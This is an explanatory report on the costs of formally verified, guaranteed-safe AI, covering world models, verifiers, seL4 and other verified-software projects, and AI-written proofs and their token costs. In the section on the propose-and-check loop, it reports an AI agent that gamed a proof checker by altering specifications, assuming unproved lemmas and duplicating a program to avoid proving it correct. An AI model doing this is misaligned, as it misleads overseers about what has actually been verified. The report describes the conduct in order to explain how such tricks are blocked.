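# Projected performance and cost penalties of formally verified and guaranteed-safe AI systems

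## What a safety guarantee consists of and how its cost is measured

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is either a proof that the system stays within stated limits or a proven upper bound on the probability that it leaves them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and gave it a common structure. The paper takes civil engineering as its precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

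Developers today judge AI systems mostly by testing them. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls testing and simulation crucial for critical systems but says they cannot provide formal guarantees. A car that drives a million miles without a test driver's help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate no longer applies if driving conditions change, for example because human drivers learn to bully self-driving cars.

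To guarantee safety, somebody also has to specify what counts as safe and build a model of the system's surroundings. Checking takes time, and the system may have to forgo useful actions that nobody can prove harmless. The total penalty is unknown because nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind and measured it. The existing figures do not deserve equal weight, since they include measurements of single components, analogies from neighbouring fields such as verified software, projections by supporters and sceptics of the approach, and worked illustrations.

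### The three components, with a battery as the example

Suppose a neural network trained by trial and error controls a large battery on a local electricity network. Every few minutes it decides how fast to charge or discharge the battery, and it earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when power is expensive. If the battery charges fast on an evening when households are already using a lot of power, it can overload the transformer or cable that supplies the neighbourhood. This example is hypothetical, but the University of Oxford's *Sageflex Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid Edge Flexibility*, a project on learned control in power systems, gives the lack of safety guarantees as the reason system operators do not adopt such controllers.

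The controller follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Dalrymple and colleagues then add three things to it.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. It covers how the battery responds to a command, how current flows through the local cables, and how household demand changes with the weather. It is separate from any picture of the world the neural network may have formed in training. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that the probability of overloading the transformer in a given year must stay below some limit. The *verifier* is the procedure that uses the world model to check whether the controller, or a single one of its outputs, meets the specification.

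In symbols, let *O* be the possible observations, *A* the actions and *S* the states of the world. Write Δ(*X*) for the probability distributions over a set *X*, and P(*X*) for the collection of its subsets. With Π as the set of all policies and *M* as the set of all world models, the formal definition runs:

- policy π: (*O* × *A*)* × *O* → Δ(*A*)
- world model *m*: *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*))
- safety specification ψ: Π × *M* → [0, 1]
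- verifier *V*: Π × *M* → P([0, 1])

The policy turns the history of observations and actions into a distribution over the next action. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes that score or bounds on it. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a range that the people responsible have declared permissible. For power infrastructure, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the framework, suggested on The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?* aiming for a figure like a one-in-a-million chance of violating the specification.

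The world model in the second line returns a *set* of probability distributions, where an ordinary simulator would return one, and this has large consequences for cost. A single distribution can represent a known risk, such as a 5% chance of a heatwave, while a set can represent ignorance of the risk itself. Nobody has a precise model of when everyone on a street will plug in their cars, so the world model may include a range of behaviours, and the specification must then hold for each of them. The battery has to be operated more conservatively as that range widens.

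The components must be defined in compatible terms. For example, the specification can refer to "overload" only if the world model predicts a quantity that corresponds to it. Without a world model, a verifier can still prove relations between inputs and outputs, such as that the controller never commands full charging when a sensor reads above some value. But it needs a world model to prove anything about outcomes in the world, such as whether the transformer then overheats.

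When the verifier finds a proof, it can produce a proof certificate, a record that a small trusted program can check. This program can be a few hundred lines of readable, human-written code, even though finding the proof may take enormous effort. While the system is running, a monitor should also compare observations with the world model's predictions, and a backup system should take over when the two diverge. Switching off the main controller is not always safe, for example when a car is on a motorway or when the neighbourhood has come to rely on the battery at the evening peak.

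"Guaranteed" covers a wide range of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. Intermediate levels include black-box simulators, causal models that experts have audited and, at level 4, provably sound abstractions of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues also grade verifiers, from level 0 to level 10. Most of the lower levels are forms of testing, and they regard only levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. A cost estimate for a guarantee therefore means little unless it specifies which levels were achieved.

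### What the guarantee leaves to trust

A proof about the battery applies only to the battery as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If a policy provably satisfies its specification over *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, with an error probability of one in ten thousand per step, the assured probability falls to about 90% over a thousand steps, even if the proof is perfect.

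They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that the other methods share the problem. It doesn't show whether anyone can make ε small enough at an acceptable cost.

The specification can also fail. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A verifier checks only whether the system meets its specification. If the battery's specification covers the transformer but omits the cable, even a flawless proof will not prevent the cable from burning.

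A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct, without proof, for the guarantee to hold. It includes the world model, the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. For example, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that decompression exactly reverses compression for inputs under one gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a 2026 fuzzing experiment in which another AI agent ran the program on about 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside the proofs. One was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, on which every Lean program depends. The other was a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no specification.

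A convenience setting can also enlarge the trusted base. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. The proof used an option that settles claims by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one string operation, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean's core checker was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

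In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in a guarantee will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. If so, cheaper proofs will shift more of a guarantee's expense to auditing than they eliminate.

### Four things one can verify

Verified software, verified neural networks and verified actions support different claims, and their costs fall at different times.

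When an AI system writes software, as with lean-zip, the verifier can check the program without examining the AI that wrote it. The world model then needs only assumptions about the program's inputs and what an attacker can do, and the verifier checks each version once. For the battery, this would cover the code that reads meters and sends commands, but not the outputs of a neural network inside that code.

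The verifier can instead examine the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the standard question as whether any input *x* in a region *X* makes the network *f* produce an output *f*(*x*) in a forbidden set *Y*. For example, *f* might be the controller, and the question whether it ever commands full charging when the measured load is near the limit, allowing for sensor error. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network, and retraining the network means repeating the verification. A proof that no such input exists also covers only one decision at a time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a verified property of a network offers practical assurance only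 once somebody connects it to the requirements of the whole system.

A third approach treats the network as a black box and checks *each action as it is taken*. A filter between the network and the battery passes or stops every command. One example is a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that a model shows to be unsafe. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to software agents. It treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the layer around it enforces a given policy on external effects, whatever the AI proposes. The guarantee therefore doesn't require trust in the AI or its training, but it still depends on the written policy, the match between modelled and real effects, the verification tool and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. The proof of such a filter is done once, but running the filter adds overhead to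 every decision.

Finally, the verifier can check *a whole policy*, meaning the controller together with its surroundings over time. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a function *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) giving the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so a policy can be a map from states to actions. For the battery, a state might combine its charge, the local load, the power price, the hour and the temperature of the transformer.

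Checking each decision separately may not keep a transformer safe, because it heats up over hours and a series of commands that each look harmless can end in an overload. Marzari and colleagues make the more general point that a policy robust at every step may still violate safety as small errors compound. Analysing whole trajectories catches such violations, but the computation can grow exponentially with the complexity of the specification, and the result is only as accurate as the transition probabilities. A filter that looks far enough ahead can also catch them, but it needs much the same world model.

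### Three measures of cost

*Performance loss* is the share of task value that a system loses compared with the same system without the guarantee. For the battery, this is the trading income lost because the verifier could not approve a profitable command. *Run-time overhead* is the extra computation or delay that checking adds to each decision. *Development cost* is the labour, computing and data needed to build and maintain the guarantee.

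AI safety researchers call the extra burden of making an AI system behave as intended an "alignment tax". Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time and computing. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time needed to turn a trained model into one fit for release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety proposals similarly, by performance, cost and date.

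Leike's development tax corresponds closely to development cost. His performance tax covers both performance loss and run-time overhead, because he converts lost capability into computation. If an aligned model needs T% more computing per task to match its old score, the tax is T%. Generating two answers every time and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. (Leike gives 40% for generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but by his own definition the figure is 30%, since the first answer was needed anyway.) This conversion suits a language model that improves with more attempts, but it suits a guarantee less well. If the specification rules out the battery's most profitable action, no amount of extra computing will make that action available again, so performance loss and run-time overhead need to be measured separately. Leike's third tax, delay, has no measure of its own here. Delay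 counts toward development cost when it takes the form of months of work, but a project with a low development cost can still be late.

The tolerable tax depends on the setting. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. For AI systems that do alignment research, he could accept a factor of ten or even a hundred, because that research is a small part of the cost of developing a new model. If the research would take 1% of the development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise its share to 11% of that original budget.

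Development cost also depends on how widely developers can spread it. Leike estimated that alignment work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost very roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and noted that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly hope that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, each new AI system will be much cheaper to verify, whereas thorough testing costs the full amount every time. This projection is most plausible where many systems share one specification and one world model, and less plausible for systems such as batteries on differently wired networks, which would share less.

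### The choice of baseline

Each of these costs is a difference from a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses an unaligned alternative as the baseline, with "no tax" at one extreme and the loss of all performance at the other. For the battery, the equivalent baseline is the same controller without restraints. This comparison isolates the effect of the guarantee, and performance loss in the strict sense always refers to it. However, it can mislead if operators refuse to connect an unrestrained controller, because the baseline income is then a simulated figure that nobody could have earned.

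In many industries, a fairer comparison is with an AI system that undergoes ordinary testing and human review. Such a system also incurs the costs of test suites, staff who approve decisions, approval delays, and accidents that these checks fail to prevent. A formal guarantee that replaces some of this work might add little net cost or even save money. But it might instead add to the cost of testing, since someone still has to check whether the world model is accurate.

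The third candidate baseline is the human or conventional process that the AI would replace. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from the British research agency ARIA, uses this baseline in its goal of beating existing operations on both performance and robustness. Electricity grids have room for such improvement. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. Operators cannot see in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. A battery controller held to a strict specification could earn much less than it would without one and still do better than a cautious fixed schedule.

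The choice of baseline can determine whether the performance tax is positive or negative. People who rated answers for OpenAI preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the tax is negative when measured against the raw model. Leike added that the comparison left out content restrictions, which could impose their own tax by making a model refuse legitimate requests.

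## Human-written proofs: labour costs and the speed of verified software

Software that people verified by hand has the longest cost record of any part of a guaranteed-safe system. AI systems have made proofs much cheaper to write since 2025, but the older projects still show which parts of the work are expensive and whether verified programs run slowly. These projects are only analogies for AI, because they concern conventional code with a precise specification.

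The best documented example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In July 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. The proof uses three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds memory details. One proof links the abstract specification to the executable one, and another links the executable one to the C code. The researchers wrote both in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step, though people must supply much of the argument.

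### What the seL4 proof cost

The fullest accounts are in Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). Most of the figures below are the team's rough, conservative estimates, and the last is a projection.

| What the figure counts | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Proof, specifications and general-purpose tools | 20.5 |
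| Kernel and proof together, including tools | 22.7 |
| Kernel and proof for a new kernel, using the same methods | 8 |

The proof specific to seL4 took five times as much labour as the kernel. Another nine person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, which is the main reason the team expected a second kernel to take much less labour.

Published totals differ mostly because writers count different things. Heiser (2009), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, gives a total of 25 person-years, including 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for the tools. A magazine article later claimed that verified development costs 25 times as much as development with no testing at all. Toby Murray (2015), who worked on the proofs, could see how the raw total might lead to that claim, but recommended using the 2014 figures instead. Line counts differ for the same reason.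 The usual figure of 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C includes software-generated proofs. Gernot Heiser points out in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on his blog microkerneldude, that people wrote 165,000 lines. The total had passed 600,000 by 2017, but that included proofs of security properties and of other components.

The 2014 paper puts the cost at $362 per line of C for all 22.7 person-years, and at $127 for a projected repeat of the project. Heiser's blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) says that a figure of under $400 excludes one-off tools, but the 2014 calculation includes them. Scaling the cost by labour gives roughly $220 per line without them. An industry rule of thumb for security certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard, is $1,000 per line. The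 team's first paper misprinted this as $10,000. Heiser's 2009 slides repeat the error, comparing $87 million for certifying seL4 with $6 million for verifying it, when the certification figure should be $8.7 million.

How much labour verification adds to ordinary development depends on the baseline. A standard estimating tool puts a conventional kernel of this size, with no assurance, at 4 person-years, so seL4 took five to six times as much labour. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) accordingly gives a factor of about five. But an experienced team needed about 6 person-years for Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel. seL4 took 2.3 times as much labour as Pistachio if work on the tools is excluded, and 3.8 times as much if it is included.

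Verification also exposed 144 defects in the kernel's code. Students using the kernel and other engineers starting to move it to a second type of processor had already exposed 16 others before the C proof started in earnest. The first proof also reduced the work needed for later ones, because the team could prove security properties about the short abstract specification and transfer them to the C code. A proof that programs cannot alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, and a proof that they cannot read it without permission took 40.7. The team estimated that proving the second property directly on the C code would have needed at least 20 person-years.

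### Re-proving after a change

When engineers change a verified program, they must also repair its proof. For seL4, the effort this took depended less on the amount of new code than on the invariants the change disturbed. An invariant is a fact that every operation must preserve, for example that a reference always points to an object of the expected type.

Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to build and about a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months, and re-proving the kernel took 1.5 to 2 person-years, because the new features introduced invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve.

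One change affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The team had added single-use permissions that let a program answer a message. The kernel had to create and delete these permissions while running, which broke several existing invariants about permissions. However, the team reports that it no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

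### Why proof effort outgrows the program

About 80% of the labour on the first of the two seL4 proofs went into establishing invariants. A larger kernel tends to have more operations and more invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant. If both numbers double, there are four times as many combinations to check.

Three studies of the seL4 project suggest that the labour of verification grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues' *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* found that the length of the specification for each kernel call rises in proportion to the length of its code. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found that labour rises in proportion to lines of proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues' *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015)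 examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other projects. It found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions in it. Together these results imply that a specification of size *S* needs labour of about *cS*², where *c* is a constant that differs between projects, so a specification ten times as large would need about a hundred times the labour.

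That is an extrapolation, because the quadratic relationship holds between lemmas within a project and nobody has measured it across a range of whole programs. Klein and colleagues also note that the three studies measured slightly different things, and that the relationship is usually much weaker when one counts definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A wider study of about 200 proof developments found a good fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among those.

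If the relationship does hold, dividing a program into parts should save labour. With *k* independent parts of equal size, the total falls from *cS*² to *k* · *c*(*S*/*k*)² = *cS*²/*k*. Heiser calls this argument vastly over-simplified, because the specifications of the parts usually add up to more than the original specification and somebody must also prove that the parts work together. He also doubts that dividing seL4 would help, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else.

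People often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is about 19 for seL4 and about 6 for SeKVM, a verified hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine). Heiser considers such comparisons nearly meaningless, because the ratio depends on how much the specification requires. For the same sorting code, it is fairly easy to prove that the output is in order, but it takes more work to prove that the output also contains exactly the numbers that went in.

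### CompCert and IronFleet

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code, with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C source prescribes. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), by its creator Xavier Leroy, puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. About 14% of those lines define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are proof, or between five and six lines of proof per line of algorithm. The work divided easily because CompCert translates the program in a series of passes, each with its own proof. Leroy also avoided some proofs by having an unverified program propose which values to keep in the processor's fast registers and a small verified checker accept or reject the proposal.

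In the Microsoft Research project *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015) verified two distributed systems, in which several machines have to cooperate despite lost messages and crashes. One is a library that keeps copies of a service consistent, and the other is a store that spreads data over many machines. Together they have about 5,100 lines of implementation and 39,000 lines of proof, and took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. An automated solver filled in many of the smaller proof steps, which Isabelle users at the time often had to spell out.

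### How fast verified programs run

A human-written proof adds no run-time overhead itself, because engineers check it before release and the computer runs only the program. Verified software is slower only when developers choose simpler code to keep the proof manageable, or when the fastest version has not yet been verified. A proof can also shorten code by showing that a check is unnecessary. In one case, the seL4 team used known invariants to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

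The most important measure of a microkernel's speed is how long it takes to pass a message between programs. In the 2014 measurements, this took 227 processor cycles in verified seL4 and 188 in the best unverified version, a difference of 21%. Some of the early slowdown came from fixing errors. An unverified version had needed 224 cycles, but verification uncovered rare cases that it handled wrongly, and the extra checks raised the figure to 259 before further tuning reduced it. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the 188-cycle version, but did not think every small gain justified another proof.

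The performance loss is larger for interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. The guaranteed worst-case delay was 481 microseconds, although the longest delay the team observed was 95. The team thought 60 microseconds was achievable if the kernel did not have to be verified, not far from the 41 it calculated for QNX, a commercial system. Reaching that speed would require the kernel to pause in the middle of complex operations. Each possible pause would add new invariants, most of them hard to prove, so the team accepted the slower response, which is tolerable for many real-time systems but not all.

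CompCert's speed penalty depends on how much the compiler it is compared with optimises. Leroy compared it with GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, on a PowerPC processor. Programs compiled with CompCert ran more than twice as fast as those GCC compiled without optimisation, but on average 7% slower than those GCC compiled at its basic optimisation level (-O1) and 12% slower than those at the next level (-O2). He considered the set of test programs too small for firm conclusions. IronFleet's penalty was larger. Its replication library reached a little over 40% of the peak throughput of an unverified counterpart, and its data store reached 25% to 75% of that of Redis, a popular unverified store. One reason is that IronFleet's code mostly uses data structures that never change once created, which are easier to reason about but slower.

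Cryptography is the clearest case of verified code that loses almost no speed. Developers of the HACL* library write and verify each algorithm in a language called F*, then translate it to C without the proofs. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) found it about as fast as the best unverified C code, but 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than assembly code that experts had tuned for particular processors. Its successor, EverCrypt, closed much of that gap by verifying assembly code as well. For Curve25519, a common method of agreeing on a secret key, Protzenko, Parno and colleagues (2020) measured about 113,600 cycles for EverCrypt and about 115,100 for the fastest unverified version they tested. Cryptography suits verification because the programs are short, have exact mathematical specifications, and are so widely used that even a laborious optimisation is worth proving correct.

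### HACMS: verified software on real vehicles

Between 2012 and 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether such software could protect vehicles from hackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked first with a small quadcopter and then with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers broke into the original helicopter software and gained enough control to crash the aircraft or send it anywhere.

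Engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on top of seL4, which kept the parts of the system separate. They moved the camera software into a compartment with its own copy of Linux, and put communications, encryption and mission control into separate components. According to Quanta Magazine (2016), the Red Team then had six weeks with the helicopter and failed to disrupt its operation. In February 2017 the aircraft flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems, but the aircraft kept flying safely, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

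Most of the software on the helicopter was unverified. The communications, encryption and mission components were written in a language that rules out common memory errors, but nobody had proved that they worked correctly, and the network code was ordinary C. Boeing engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, did most of the rebuilding. The successful defence followed years of repairs. AFRL (2017), the final report on the programme's attack testing, records numerous vulnerabilities found during that time.

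HACMS is evidence that an expensive proof of one small component can protect a much larger unverified system. Putting a verified filter around a neural network relies on the same idea. Klein and colleagues conclude that engineers can build such systems quickly and for less than the cost of traditional testing, but only where the system's structure is enough to secure the desired property. Isolation did not stop a compromised camera from sending false data, so the mission software still had to check what it received.

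## AI-written proofs: what they cost now

The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years because people had to supply most of the argument. Language models can now write such arguments, so a proof mainly requires computing and people's time to decide what to prove.

### The propose-and-check loop

A person, or a model under a person's direction, first states a theorem in a formal language, for example that a program never reads outside its own memory. A language model writes a candidate proof, and a proof checker either accepts it or returns an error showing which step failed. The model revises the proof until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this job suits language models unusually well because the checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects any nonsense they invent.

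*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes how an AI agent wrote proofs in a trial at the software consultancy Tweag. The agent guessed each proof in full before running the checker. The first guess was almost always far from correct, and the agent then changed it piece by piece until it passed. When an error showed that a lemma was missing from another file, the agent added it there, a tedious chore that older proof automation left to people.

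If each attempt costs *g* to generate and *k* to check, and the model needs *n* attempts, the proof costs about *n*(*g* + *k*) + *h*, where *h* is the cost of human attention. A longer proof raises *g*, because the model has to write more tokens (word fragments), and *k*, because checking takes longer. But nobody has to read the proof, so its length adds little to *h* and is a poorer guide to labour than it was for seL4.

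The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the stated theorem, and an agent trying to get a proof accepted may change the theorem. Spiwack's agent altered his specifications and assumed lemmas it should have proved. Once, it duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was still correct. Developers can block most of these tricks by locking the approved statements and listing every axiom that the finished proof uses. The list also exposes the compiled-code option that Trail of Bits used for its nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

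### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the loop to software that other people had already written, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project started from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

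A fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs. Researchers converted each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, which was used to verify CompCert. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

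The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The whole seL4 project had accumulated roughly that much proof by 2017, but these 600,000 lines cover a single program and prove a much weaker property. Nobody needs to read them, and no team of people could have written them at a reasonable cost.

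The specifications took little work to write because the tests already existed. But a program that returns wrong answers without crashing satisfies this kind of theorem. In two other experiments the researchers proved more. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof didn't establish how well that description fitted the real language, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

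The attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Finding these bugs by other means would also have cost money, which offsets part of the expense.

Claude's proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, whereas most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. Each program runs in a single thread with a fixed memory limit, on a model of Linux, with all its library code built in. The proofs do not cover bugs caused by threads interfering with each other, by libraries loaded while the program runs, or by faulty hardware. The count of 239 includes only successes, and Anthropic is separately publishing specifications for targets that it could not prove.

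Work on other processors followed within weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program, although x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. These properties are much more demanding than the absence of crashes. One of them, forward secrecy, means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

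### Tokens and prices

The largest published token count for a single proof is about six billion output tokens, used for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in 2026. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, at roughly 460 tokens per line, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans guided the mathematics only with occasional short instructions about which part to do next.

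Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of theorem statements showing each agent what remains to be proved. Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking, and describes each theorem in plain language so that other agents can find and reuse it. Token costs therefore depend on how developers organise the agents as well as on the model.

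*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) provides the most detailed accounts for a small project. Over five weeks, Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents, which wrote a verified compiler, the design of a small processor and formal proofs in number theory. For the last 4.86 days, a meter recorded 28.07 million output tokens while the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean. Hickey gives the rate as 376 output tokens per inserted line, but his totals give about 493. Both rates include tokens used for prose and design. He warns against applying his figure to the whole project, because the agents had proved all the headline theorems before metering began.

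Hickey's rate is close to the one for Fermat's Last Theorem on either calculation. This may be partly coincidence, since a line of Lean can hold anything from a single symbol to a difficult step, but the two rates suggest a few hundred tokens per line as a rough guide for 2026.

Dollar figures are scarcer. Hickey could not calculate a cost per theorem because he paid for consumer subscriptions, which are not priced per request. *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, gives an older figure of $1.25 and 14.7 minutes for an average run of Cobblestone, a tool that proves individual theorems in Coq. Cobblestone proved at most 58% of the theorems in its tests, even with outside hints, so the average cost of a finished proof, including failed runs, was more than $1.25.

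Individuals can afford some large formalisations using AI subscriptions. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, used a subscription to formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Claude wrote over 100,000 lines of Isabelle in three weeks of nearly continuous work, while Traytel mostly encouraged it to keep going. In a smaller experiment at Anthropic, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

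Proofs are still expensive compared with the code they verify. Spiwack used the loop to build a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. He usually spent his weekly token allowance in under two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. He roughly guessed that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program. In Leike's terms, that would be a tax of about 10,000% on the token bill, although the bill for a small program is low.

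Any such figure soon goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem would cost $150,000, excluding the text the agents had to read. If the cost of proofs fell at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the same result would cost about $11,500 a year later and $900 the year after that. The estimate is based on benchmark questions, so it is only a loose guide to long proofs.

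Falling prices may also lead developers to attempt larger proofs. The seL4 studies suggested that labour grows with the square of the specification's size, but it is unclear whether token use does too. If it does, a specification ten times as large would need 100 times as many tokens. With prices falling 13-fold a year, it would take almost two years for the larger proof to cost what the smaller one costs now.

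### The work that remains for people

The human attention that proofs require has fallen less than the cost of writing them. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker enforces Move's rules on access to data. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, reports that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey devised the new proof strategies. If that estimate is right, using Claude cut the time by a factor of about four or five.

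Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, saved a similar proportion. Its researchers had written a paper on a privacy technique, with 30 pages of new arguments that no outside expert had yet reviewed. Dalal estimates in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that formalising the main theorems took one to two times as many human hours as writing the paper. As a rule of thumb, experts often need ten times as long as the writing took, but Succinct did not formalise the same paper by hand for comparison.

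Claude wrote Succinct's proofs largely on its own, and most of the human hours went into definitions and theorem statements. Dalal's team reviewed these over dozens of rounds, because Claude's versions were often hard to read and sometimes subtly wrong. For example, Claude would replace "for every *x* there is a *y*" with the stronger "there is one *y* that works for every *x*". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the model. The work also uncovered an error in the paper, which had claimed a stronger form of privacy for one protocol than it provides.

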